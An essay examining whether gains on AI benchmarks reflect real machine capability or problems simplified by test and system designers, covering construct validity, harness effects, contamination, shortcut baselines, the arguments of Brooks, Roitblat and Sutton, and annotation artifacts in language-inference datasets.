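# Whether gains on AI benchmarks show machine capability or tasks simplified by their designers

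## What a benchmark score measures and how a task can be simplified

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. GPQA-Diamond, a typical benchmark, has 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each, so a system that answers 150 correctly scores about 76%. AI companies publish such scores when they release a model, and journalists, customers and regulators rely on them to judge how good the model is and how fast the field is progressing.

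*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarking to the late 1980s. DARPA, a US defence agency that had funded AI research through decades of unkept promises, wanted to know whether its funding was producing progress. It chose concrete problems with public data for building systems, then scored the systems on data their builders had not seen.

A benchmark score can rise because machines have become more capable. It can also rise because the people who built the test or the system removed the hard parts of the problem, so that a fairly simple method does well on what remains. Deciding between these explanations requires some idea of what the score measures.

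### From a score to a claim about ability

A benchmark score is an average over the items of one test. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, it also estimates how the model would do on more problems of the same kind if the items are a random sample from a larger population of problems, the model never saw them in training, and there are enough of them. Any wider claim needs further assumptions, which require their own justification. A model that solves 90% of a set of grade-school word problems can probably solve other grade-school word problems. Whether it can "reason mathematically" depends on whether such problems are representative of mathematical reasoning, which scores alone cannot show.

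A capability is what a system can do across a range of tasks and conditions, and nobody can measure it directly. Psychologists had the same problem with intelligence and personality, and AI researchers have borrowed their term "construct validity", the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) traces the term to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that one way to look for construct validity is to compare scores on different tests. Scores on two tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate, and more strongly with each other than with scores on a test of something else.

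*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that each introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. A keyword search and a language model narrowed 46,114 papers, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, to 522, from which 29 experts selected the final set. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of the definitions concerned contested concepts such as harmlessness. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Another 12.3% took all their items from easily available datasets, and 27.0% took some of their items from them. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, and only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

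Branford and Kraft conclude from these counts that many benchmarks are "largely useless", which seems too strong, because a paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a decent test. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for school mathematics, and want more clarity only when people use it to measure logical reasoning. The review's coding also involved judgement. On the 46 papers that two reviewers read, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences. Still, for close to half of the benchmarks it covers, readers have to work out for themselves why the score should reflect the ability.

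An older objection concerns tests presented as measures of *general* ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. The paper compares that museum to ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a suite of English-language tasks. GLUE's makers gathered 30 proposals from colleagues and dropped some because of licensing or awkward formats. ImageNet took its categories almost unchanged from a database of English words that researchers in another field had built for another purpose. Neither collection came from a theory of what seeing or understanding language involves. Yet in 2021 Microsoft called a high score on GLUE's successor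 "an important milestone toward general AI".

Raji and colleagues oppose repairing such tests by adding tasks, since a larger collection would have the same problem. They recommend benchmarks for narrow, well-described jobs. For broader questions, they recommend other methods, such as sorting a system's errors by type or disabling its components one at a time. Their argument is about what can be inferred from a score, so the much better models released since 2021 do not refute it. It leaves open whether a haphazard test might still track something broad. Scores on quite different benchmarks tend to rise together, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes, and there is more than one explanation for that.

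### Where people can simplify a task

Task simplification is any choice by people that removes part of a problem before the machine meets it. A driving test makes a familiar comparison, because everyone knows that passing one and being able to drive are different things. The designers of a test or a system can simplify at six points:

1. They choose the items. A test centre in a quiet town has no motorway nearby, so no candidate there has to join one. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators: its authors pick numbers that are easy to handle on paper, and a good score there does not predict performance on larger numbers.
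2. They represent the problem in some form. A theory paper shows a junction as a clean diagram from above, and the candidate never has to make sense of it through a wet windscreen. In ImageNet, the object tends to sit in the middle of the picture.
3. They select the relevant facts. An examiner who mentions the cyclist on the left has done the noticing for the driver. So has the author of a word problem that contains every number the solution needs and no others.
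4. They limit the possible actions. An automatic car has no clutch to get wrong. A multiple-choice question cuts an unlimited range of replies down to four.
5. They build the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and view of the task. Parking sensors and a reversing camera do something similar for a nervous candidate.
6. They choose what the grader counts, the grader being the procedure, often automatic, that decides whether an answer is correct. A driver who takes forty minutes over a ten-minute trip passes if the fault sheet has no box for it. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer, which suits problems that have one short answer.

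These simplifications aren't cheating, and a test that fixed no part of the task would be impossible to score. Designers can also accidentally make a test harder than the job. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a system able to do a task may still fail it because of a CAPTCHA, a limit on the number of requests or a button that works unreliably.

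### What can change after the test exists

If the items, harness and grader stay the same while the score rises from 60% to 90%, something about the system changed. Any simplification made when the test was designed affects what the score means, and that meaning is the same at 60% as at 90%. The system has improved at the simplified task, just as a learner who gets better at the quiet-town route has improved at quiet-town driving.

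Few tests stay fixed in practice. The harness matters most for agents, models that act over many steps by running commands or editing files. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, which is made by the model's developer. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports differences between harnesses of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on a related benchmark.

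Two studies from October 2026 make the harness look less important. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a test of three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks, in which the harness explained 0.3% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. The harness's share is small partly because of how variance is calculated. When success rates are near one half, a ten-point gap between two harnesses explains only 1% of the variance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that swapping the harness changed the outcome on about as many tasks as rerunning the same harness did. It also cites an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Well-made harnesses probably differ little on average, but a badly connected one can greatly lower a good model's score. When two models run in different harnesses, the gap between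 their scores may partly reflect how well engineers built or connected those harnesses.

Smaller choices also affect scores. Anthropic kept the Claude model, harness and tasks the same, varied only the computing resources, and found that the success rate rose as it allowed more of them. Prompts matter less than they used to, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with one model on GPQA-Diamond and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could produce with so few questions.

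Developers can also train a model for a test's format without using its questions. Training runs increasingly resemble benchmarks, according to Kapoor and colleagues, and Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a training platform. A model may therefore have practised on tasks very close to those in the test, even if it never saw the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that such training distorts evaluations.

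The choice of the next test also affects how fast progress appears. Kapoor and colleagues list five well-known benchmarks that acquired successors within two years. Designers who build a successor from problems that current systems get wrong will make progress look slow at first. Using only problems that a program can grade limits the test to the kind of work on which systems have improved fastest.

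### Three readings of a gain, and four checks

A gain on a benchmark can have three explanations. The system may be more capable, in which case it should also do better on related work outside the test. The designers may have solved part of the problem themselves when they built the test or the harness; some critics hold that people do the hard part in most of AI's successes. Or the system may have become better suited to the particular test. Contamination, in which test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, has this effect, as do practice on the format and shortcuts, which are patterns in the test items that give the right answer without the intended ability.

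Even honest developers find it hard to avoid fitting their systems to a benchmark because, as Kapoor and colleagues observe, a task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. Developers are also not always scrupulous. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the team behind the company's Llama 4 "used different models for different benchmarks".

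The three readings can be combined. A thirty-point rise might come partly from the cause each one describes, and the contributions are unlikely to separate neatly, because a better tool only helps a model that can use it.

Researchers have four checks for telling whether a benchmark gain reflects machine capability or a simplified task. They can run a simple baseline, a deliberately basic method, to see how much of the score it can achieve. They can use input ablation, which means withholding part of a question, such as the passage or the image, to see whether the system still answers correctly. They can use task modification, which means changing an item in a way that should not matter to someone with the intended ability. And they can restore a removed step, so that the machine has to do some of the work the designers had done for it.

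In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on only the answer options from multiple-choice exams, with the questions hidden. It scored 39% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on a harder version, where guessing gives 10%. Multiple choice also removes the step of producing an answer. To restore it, the researchers took away the options and had models write their own answers, which a second model compared with the correct ones. In one example, DeepSeek v3 picked the right option from the list but wrote a wrong answer without it.

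### An invented example

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, so that guessing gives 25%. A method that never sees the questions gets 60%. Last year's model also scored 60%, and this year's scores 90%. The usual way to allow for a baseline is to rescale:

rescaled score = (score − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

| | Raw score | Rescaled, baseline 25 | Rescaled, baseline 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
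| Last year's model | 60% | 47% | 0% |
| This year's model | 90% | 87% | 75% |

The last column gives minimums, so it does not show that last year's model had no ability beyond the shortcut. The question-blind method got 60 items right and missed 40. This year's model got 90 right, of which at most 60 can be items the blind method also got, so it must have solved at least 30 of the other 40, or 75%. For last year's model the minimum is zero, but its 60 correct answers could include all 40 of the items the blind method missed. Finding the actual number would require comparing the answers item by item. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) also warns against simple subtraction. When the researchers tested models on altered items, they found no sign that the models owed their ranking to shortcuts.

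Suppose someone alters the items and this year's model drops to 70%. Some of the 90% evidently depended on the original items, unless the altered ones are harder. If the alteration destroyed the shortcut and the blind method fell to 25%, then 25% is the right baseline for the new items, and 70% rescales to 60%. With the old baseline of 60%, it would rescale to only 25%. Neither figure shows how much of the *gain* was real, because that also depends on last year's model. If last year's model gets 35% on the altered items, the improvement there is 35 points, larger than the 30 points on the original test. If it gets 65%, most of the original gain was fit to the test.

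A strong baseline shows that a dataset contains a shortcut, but it doesn't show whether a given model uses that shortcut, because the baseline is a different model, as *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) stresses. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model relied on such shortcuts in a task where it judges how one sentence bears on another, such as whether the second follows from the first. They took items that a crude method could solve and rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed, but kept the sentence that gave the original answer away. A model that relied on that sentence would have kept its old answer. Across 600 such items, the full model got between 75% and 90% right on seven of the eight kinds of edit and 42% on the eighth,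 which suggests that it mostly used the context but sometimes did not.

Answering a multiple-choice question correctly from the options alone can take some ability. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer options and read a sample of the models' written reasoning. Some of it was silly, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to infer the missing question. On a set of school science questions, when a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if its answer was correct and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong. Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the questions were in the models' training data.

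A test can contain shortcuts even if a model that sees only part of each question scores poorly, because some shortcuts depend on how two parts of the question match. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a model that saw only the second of two sentences. Adding the last noun of the first sentence let it solve 15% of the items it had previously failed.

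## The argument that people do the hard part, and the replies

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made the best-known early case that people do the hard part of AI's problems. He wrote the essay *Intelligence without Representation* in 1987 and published it in 1991, when most AI programs worked from short written descriptions of the world. He was mainly criticising demonstrations, but others have since applied the same reasoning to benchmark scores.

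### Brooks on abstraction

Brooks began with the blocks world, a tabletop of toy blocks that researchers used in the late 1960s and early 1970s to study planning. The researcher tells the program where every block is, for example that block A is on block B and nothing is on A. The program may move one uncovered block at a time, and it succeeds when the blocks match a target arrangement. This problem is well-structured because its starting state, allowed moves and test for success are all defined. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements and five have 501, so a program can find a plan by trying moves until a sequence works.

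When critics called the blocks world a toy, researchers moved on to restaurants, travel and medicine. Brooks thought they kept these new worlds just as small by writing down only the facts that mattered. A planning program might contain two facts about chairs, that a person can sit on them and stand on them. Real chairs vary in size, shape, strength and material, and no program of the time could find an arbitrary chair in an arbitrary photograph.

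Brooks described a puzzle in which a hungry person sits on a chair in a room where a banana hangs just out of reach. Once someone has reduced the room to PERSON, CHAIR and BANANA and listed the possible actions, the program only has to find the right order: move the chair, stand on it, take the banana. A child looking at a photograph of the room would first have to pick out the chair and see that it could serve as a step. Researchers did this abstraction themselves and never gave their programs the photograph. Brooks called the abstraction "the essence of intelligence and the hard part of the problems being solved".

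Brooks blamed the same practice for AI programs' failures outside their usual cases. MYCIN, a 1970s program, was expert at diagnosing bacterial infections from facts that doctors typed in, but it had no model of a human body. If a doctor told it that a patient's aorta had ruptured and the patient was losing a pint of blood a minute, Brooks wrote, MYCIN would look for a bacterial cause. Before MYCIN ran, a person had to decide that the patient probably had an infection.

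One defence is that this is an ordinary division of labour, in which some researchers work on planning, others work on vision, and somebody eventually connects the two. Brooks doubted that the parts would fit. A robot's sensors differ from human ones, so a planner built for human descriptions may not work with what the robot detects. Those descriptions also come from introspection, which may be a poor guide to what human brains use. And the right description depends on the task. "Banana", "box" and "above" are enough for reaching fruit but not for deciding whether it is rotten.

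### A law of planetary motion from two columns of numbers

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, made a similar complaint about programs that researchers offered as models of human thought. These programs started from descriptions that people had encoded by hand, so they skipped the process of making sense of complex data. The paper's examples include BACON, which rediscovered scientific laws from tables of numbers.

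BACON's best-known result was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to go round. The method is easy to follow with modern figures for three planets, taking the Earth's distance and period as 1:

| | Distance D | Period P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

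The program follows two rules. If two quantities rise together, it divides one by the other, and if one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. D and P rise together, so it computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies them to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states.

The program does find the formula, but someone gave it only the two columns it needed out of everything astronomers had recorded. Kepler had to choose distance and period himself, after years of work on other ideas, including one that fitted the planets' orbits to the five regular solids.

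Chalmers and colleagues also argued that no separate "representation module" could supply such descriptions ready-made, because perception is inseparable from the rest of thinking even in principle. Their program built its descriptions while it searched for an analogy, using small pieces of code called codelets. In a review of *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, Hofstadter's book on this work, Burns (1995) noted that the program could be criticized because its designer writes the codelets in advance. Almost any program could be criticized this way in some form, so a critic has to explain which kinds of help from the designer matter.

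### Roitblat's version

Herbert Roitblat, a data scientist, extended the argument to machine learning, in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. TechTalks' *Why AI can't solve unknown problems* quotes his 2020 book, *Algorithms Are Not Enough*, where he argues that current methods work because designers "have figured out how to structure and simplify problems" so that existing computers can deal with them. The article's own example is OpenAI Five, which mastered the video game Dota 2 after its designers simplified the rules, partly by reducing the number of playable characters.

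*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) lists 17 human contributions to language models, including the training data, the number of layers in the network, the selection of problems and the prompt. It lists only one machine contribution, which is adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly nudges each number in the direction that reduces error. Roitblat calls the human part "anthropogenic debt". He argues that a machine would have to take over this part, by creating its own representations and its own ways of judging success, before it counted as generally intelligent. He compares current models to a marathon runner who drives to within a few feet of the finish line and then walks across it.

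Roitblat's most concrete case concerns Bongard problems, which are visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two groups of six drawings, and the solver has to say what the drawings in one group share that those in the other lack, which could be almost anything visual. In 2018 a programmer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to solve them passably after changing the task. The network saw five drawings from each group and then chose which of two further drawings matched the first group, so it never had to state the rule. Kharagorgiev had also trained it on a million images made from 24 basic drawing units. Roitblat concludes that most of the intelligence in the system was Kharagorgiev's.

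In *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, Roitblat argues that current methods cannot solve insight problems at all. In an insight problem, nothing seems to work until the solver finds a new way to represent the problem, and then the answer comes quickly. In a path problem, by contrast, the solver has a starting state, a goal and a set of moves, and can usually tell whether a move brings the goal closer.

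Roitblat's main example is the mutilated checkerboard. The problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares left after two opposite corners, both red, are cut off a checkerboard. Trying arrangements one by one is hopeless for a person, since the complete board has over 12 million coverings. But every domino covers one red square and one black square, and the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black ones, so no arrangement can work. Roitblat borrows Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon's comparison of insight to giving up groping for a diamond in a dark room and looking for the light switch. He says current models can report insights that people have published, but could not solve an insight problem with no known answer.

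### The argument in steps

Together, Brooks and Roitblat give something like the following argument against reading benchmark gains as gains in capability:

1. Solving a problem consists of formulating it (choosing the relevant facts, the representation, the allowed moves and the test for success) and then working out the answer.
2. Formulating is the hard part, and the part that most needs intelligence.
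3. When AI succeeds, people have done the formulating.
4. A correct answer does not reveal how the system reached it, so a high score is no evidence of general ability.
5. Therefore a gain on a benchmark shows that people have become better at preparing problems, and does not show that machines have become more capable.

Brooks would probably object to premise 1's division between formulating a problem and solving it, as would Chalmers and colleagues, since they think that people do both at the same time. Researchers can still impose the division on a program. But if a solver can redescribe a problem halfway through, whoever wrote the question did not do all of the formulating.

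Premise 2 is true of the banana puzzle. It is also true of E = mc², which, as Roitblat says, anyone who passed school algebra can solve, though formulating it took a revolution in physics. It is false of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Fermat stated in a sentence around 1637 and which nobody proved until the 1990s. The mutilated checkerboard is also a poor fit, even though it is Roitblat's own example. The question fixes the board, the moves and what counts as success, so the problem is well structured by his definition. The hard part is the argument about colours, which the solver has to find afterwards. (Mentioning that both missing corners are red is admittedly a hint. On a plain white grid, the solver would have to invent the colouring.)

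Insight, too, may be fairly close to ordinary procedure. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes the psychologist Robert Weisberg's account, in which a solver applies existing knowledge, fails, uses the failure to restructure the problem and tries again, perhaps several times. A program could follow that cycle. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports an early test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on five insight problems than on the analytic problems, of which they solved none. This is weak evidence, because the models got partial credit for reaching an answer by a longer method and may have seen the solutions in training. New problems would be a much better test.

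The checkerboard also helps distinguish simplifying a problem for a machine from stating it clearly for anyone. One test is to give a capable person exactly the formulation that the machine received. The banana puzzle becomes trivial, which suggests that whoever wrote the formulation had already solved most of it. The checkerboard problem stays hard, so its author only stated it clearly. This test isn't enough by itself, because multiplying two fifty-digit numbers is hard for people but easy for a very short program. A second test is to try a basic method on the same problem. If that method also solves it, the problem's difficulty for people proves little about the machine's capability.

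Even a question that is clear to everyone can leave out part of the job. A written medical case gives the doctor and the machine the same findings, so the comparison is fair, but neither has to examine a patient.

### Which human choices count

Roitblat's list supports premise 3 less well than its length suggests, because it mixes choices that affect one problem with choices that affect all of them. A language model has the same number of layers whether someone asks it about dominoes or about soup. This table sorts the main entries by how closely they bear on a particular task:

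| Human choice | When people make it | Could it contain the answer to a particular problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, connections, attention heads, context size | Once, for every task | No |
| Training task, method of adjusting parameters | Once, or once per stage of training | Not directly, though training can resemble the test |
| Training data, human feedback | Before the test, sometimes with that kind of test in mind | Yes |
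| Prompt | For the test or for a single problem | Yes |
| Selection of problems | When someone designs the test | No, but it can leave only problems that a simple method solves |

Examiners don't deduct marks because pupils didn't design their own brains or choose their own curriculum, but they do object if a pupil has seen the exam questions beforehand. Training data and prompts can give away answers in a similar way, so they deserve much more suspicion than the number of layers in a model. One of Roitblat's better examples is a study of medical diagnosis in which the researchers had spent a long time refining the model's prompt.

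Roitblat's list also leaves out part of what the machine does. It includes gradient descent, which happens during training, but not the long computation a trained model carries out when it answers a question. No person planned that computation for that question. He is right that the network's structure limits which representations it can form, but the structure doesn't determine which of those it does form.

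Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, showed that Brooks's own robots depended on their designer too. Brooks built simple machines that reacted directly to what they sensed, without a symbolic description of the world. He thought that most intelligent behaviour worked this way, and Kirsh puts the proposed share at 97% of human activity. A robot of this kind might recognise a door by two corners in the right positions, which works as long as the robot stays upright and the type of door doesn't change. A person still has to do the abstraction by discovering that the two corners are a reliable sign. Kirsh counts this among the hardest problems for the designers of such robots.

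Kirsh argues more broadly that "abstractions are necessary". A controller that grasps a Coke can by looking for a streak of red will not pick up a coffee cup. To transfer a skill from one object to the other, a machine needs some description that fits both. Making tea for guests requires counting people and cups, and following advice requires some grasp of how things look from another position. Kirsh agrees with Brooks that much behaviour needs no such concepts. He objects to the remedy of doing without them, but his objection leaves the complaint about hand-made descriptions largely unanswered.

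The abstraction argument also raises the question of whether a machine needs a body to face a real problem. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real environments, because operating systems and databases are real environments too. They are also cheaper to experiment in and avoid what he considered thorny but peripheral problems of the physical world. His group at the University of Washington was building a "softbot", a software robot that carried out requests on UNIX computers. If someone asks it to send memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon, it has to find out which Mitchell they mean and how to send the memos, and the request may turn out to be impossible. Etzioni reports that the work led the group to study how to plan with incomplete information and how to mix planning with action.

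Brooks could answer that people have still done the abstraction, because an operating system divides the world into files, users and printers. That is true, but they did it for everyone who uses computers, and a human assistant given the same request would have the same help. For judging a benchmark, it matters more that nobody arranged the environment to suit the program. A successful softbot would still not show whether a machine could find the chair in the photograph.

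### Evidence without proof

In premise 4, Roitblat says that people who infer ability from success commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent. They reason that a system with general intelligence would pass the test, that this system passed, and that it therefore has general intelligence. The reasoning is invalid because something else could have produced the pass, just as, in Roitblat's example, missing cookies do not show who took them.

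He is right about proof, but it doesn't follow that benchmarks are "of no value" for inferring the cause of a success, as he also writes. Missing cookies are quite good evidence if only one child was at home. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the same result is under the other explanations.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has some ability. A system with the ability passes the test 90% of the time, and a system without it passes 60% of the time by using a shortcut. Bayes' rule then gives

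chance of ability after a pass = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%

The pass barely changes the observer's estimate. If the testers remove the shortcut, so that a system without the ability passes only 10% of the time, the same formula gives 69%. If such a system passes 90% of the time using the shortcut, the estimate stays at 20%, and only then does the test provide no evidence. Roitblat himself calls for carefully constructed experiments to test whether a competence is general. These would work by making a system without the ability unlikely to pass.

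If a test has stayed the same, a critic who attributes gains on it to human effort also has to show that people put new work into the system, through its training data, prompt or harness. That is a claim about how each system developed, and Brooks and Richard Sutton argued about it in 2019.

### Whether human work shrinks or moves

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in what researchers know. In chess, most researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when massive search beat the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, neural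 networks that learn from data have replaced methods that looked for features designed by hand, such as edges. Sutton says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but later stops helping and can hinder progress.

The vision example counts against premise 3, since choosing the features was part of formulating the problem and the machine now does it. Chess and Go are less useful to Sutton because both games come with fixed rules and a definite winner, and Roitblat can say that machines played chess well only after somebody thought of representing it as a branching tree of moves. In both games, the machine replaced human knowledge of how to solve the problem, but people had already set the problem.

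Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, replied to Sutton six days later that the human work had moved elsewhere. Engineers designed the image networks Sutton praised to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. They had not built in colour constancy, the human ability to see a thing as the same colour in different light, and one network mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Training on more labelled pictures might fix that, but people would then be supplying the knowledge through the labels, which Brooks calls "sleight of hand". He wants the total cost of a system counted, including electricity and the design of the network and special chips.

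Sutton and Brooks can both be right, because Sutton is concerned with knowledge about a particular domain and Brooks with all human effort. Developers may spend more every year on building a general model while the work needed for each new task falls. For reading a benchmark score, the work done for that task matters most. Brooks's warning about labels still applies, since training data that people prepare for one type of test is work on that task, however it is recorded. Brooks also observes that people can learn from a handful of examples where a machine may need a vast number, which is close to François Chollet's argument that built-in knowledge and training data can produce a high score.

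### A sceptical reading from 2026

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject benchmark gains as evidence of general intelligence, which they think is mathematically impossible for a machine. They argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are "non-ergodic", meaning roughly that averages over many cases do not tell you how a single case will develop. One of their examples is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chance. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5%, since one win and one loss leave 90% of the money over two rounds. They say a model that learns from past data is not guaranteed to cope with a world that keeps changing in this way.

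Landgrebe and Smith also make a more ordinary argument, that the scores themselves are unreliable. They cite a review of 55 studies, which found no method that reliably detects contamination (test questions appearing in training data) in all conditions. When researchers hid a wrong answer option from a test question, some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the test. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith connect these failures through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

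They are careful to say that a compromised benchmark cannot establish that a capability is present, but does not show that it is absent. They are less careful with the theory. Losing a guarantee of success does not make failure certain, and the gamble gives no reason to think that a model will do badly on any particular new task. They also predict that models will fail on tests with new and constantly renewed questions, on the grounds that models cannot cope with sequences absent from their training material. Yet they concede that models keep showing measurable, if more modest, performance on tests built to resist contamination. If those tests work as intended, that performance already counts against the prediction.

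### Predictions for the cases

Researchers can put back a step that designers removed, for example by giving a system the photograph instead of the list of objects. If Brooks is right, the score should fall steeply, and adding a separate component to turn the photograph into a list shouldn't fully restore it, because a method built for human descriptions may not work with anything else. On Roitblat's account, the score should recover only after people do another round of preparation. Sutton's history suggests that it will recover as general methods improve, without anyone working on that step in particular.

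A fall in the score would not decide between the two explanations, since restoring a step can make the task harder for anybody. People should attempt the restored version too, and, as with altered questions, the newer model should be compared with an older one to see whether it keeps its lead. If the lead disappears, that suggests the gain depended on the step people had done, unless both models do so badly or so well that their scores could not differ much.

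The two sides also disagree about whether the human share of the work should shrink over time. Sutton's view implies that task-specific prompts, rules and tools will become less necessary while scores hold or rise. Brooks would expect the same work to move elsewhere, most likely into training data that people have prepared for that kind of task. A simpler harness could therefore seem to support Sutton even if the work had only moved. Roitblat expects people to keep supplying the representation and the test for success until someone finds a way for machines to create their own.

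His claim that models cannot solve insight problems without known answers is the easiest to refute, because one clear counterexample would be enough. Open problems in mathematics are a good place to look for one, since they have no published solution for a model to repeat. But a person usually chose the problem and may have guided the system towards the answer.

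## Language tests that could be passed without reading everything

Test makers in the 2010s simplified their language tests largely by accident, whereas Brooks and Roitblat were mostly criticising researchers who simplified problems on purpose. The test makers paid many people to write questions, and the writers fell into habits that let a crude program pick the right answer after reading only part of a question.

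### Habits of the question writers

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, contains 570,000 sentence pairs. A system has to judge whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Understanding a sentence involves knowing roughly what follows from it, so for several years researchers used such tests to compare how well models understood language.

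SNLI's makers got the pairs by showing photo captions to crowd workers, people who do short tasks online for small payments. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true sentence mentions at least three people on the dock. The possible one adds that she wants to provide for her family. The false one is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

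The clue in the false sentence is "not". Denying something is a quick way to write a false sentence, so words such as "no" and "nobody" suggested a contradiction whatever the caption was about. Workers wrote true sentences by making the caption vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal", and possibly true ones by adding a motive. "Sleeping" suggested a contradiction because it conflicts with almost any activity, and so did "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose sample true sentence for two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors."

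Gururangan and colleagues used the second sentences alone to train fastText, a simple program that classifies a text based only on the words and word pairs it contains. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied sources, it got 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

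They then called the items that the program got right "easy" and the rest "hard", and tested three leading models on both groups. The best model scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models "rely heavily" on the clues, which slightly overstates the results. The word-counting program scores zero on the hard items by definition, so a model that gets 72.7% of them right must be doing something the program doesn't. Deleting the easy items wouldn't fix the test, because if every contradiction containing "no" disappeared, the word would become a clue to the other two labels.

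### Missing passages and misleading sentences

Reading-comprehension tests give a system a passage and a question about it. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained existing models on versions of five popular tests in which either the question or the passage was useless. They paired passages with random questions, or replaced the passage with gibberish with the possible answers scattered through it.

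| Test | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books, missing verb | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's books, missing preposition | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Who-did-What (news stories) | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN (news stories) | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia), F1 score | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 sentences of a story and the question is the next sentence with a word missing. When that word was a verb or preposition, the model did slightly better without the 20 sentences. On bAbI, a set of 20 tasks with artificial stories, models that never saw the real question still got more than half the answers right on 14 of the tasks.

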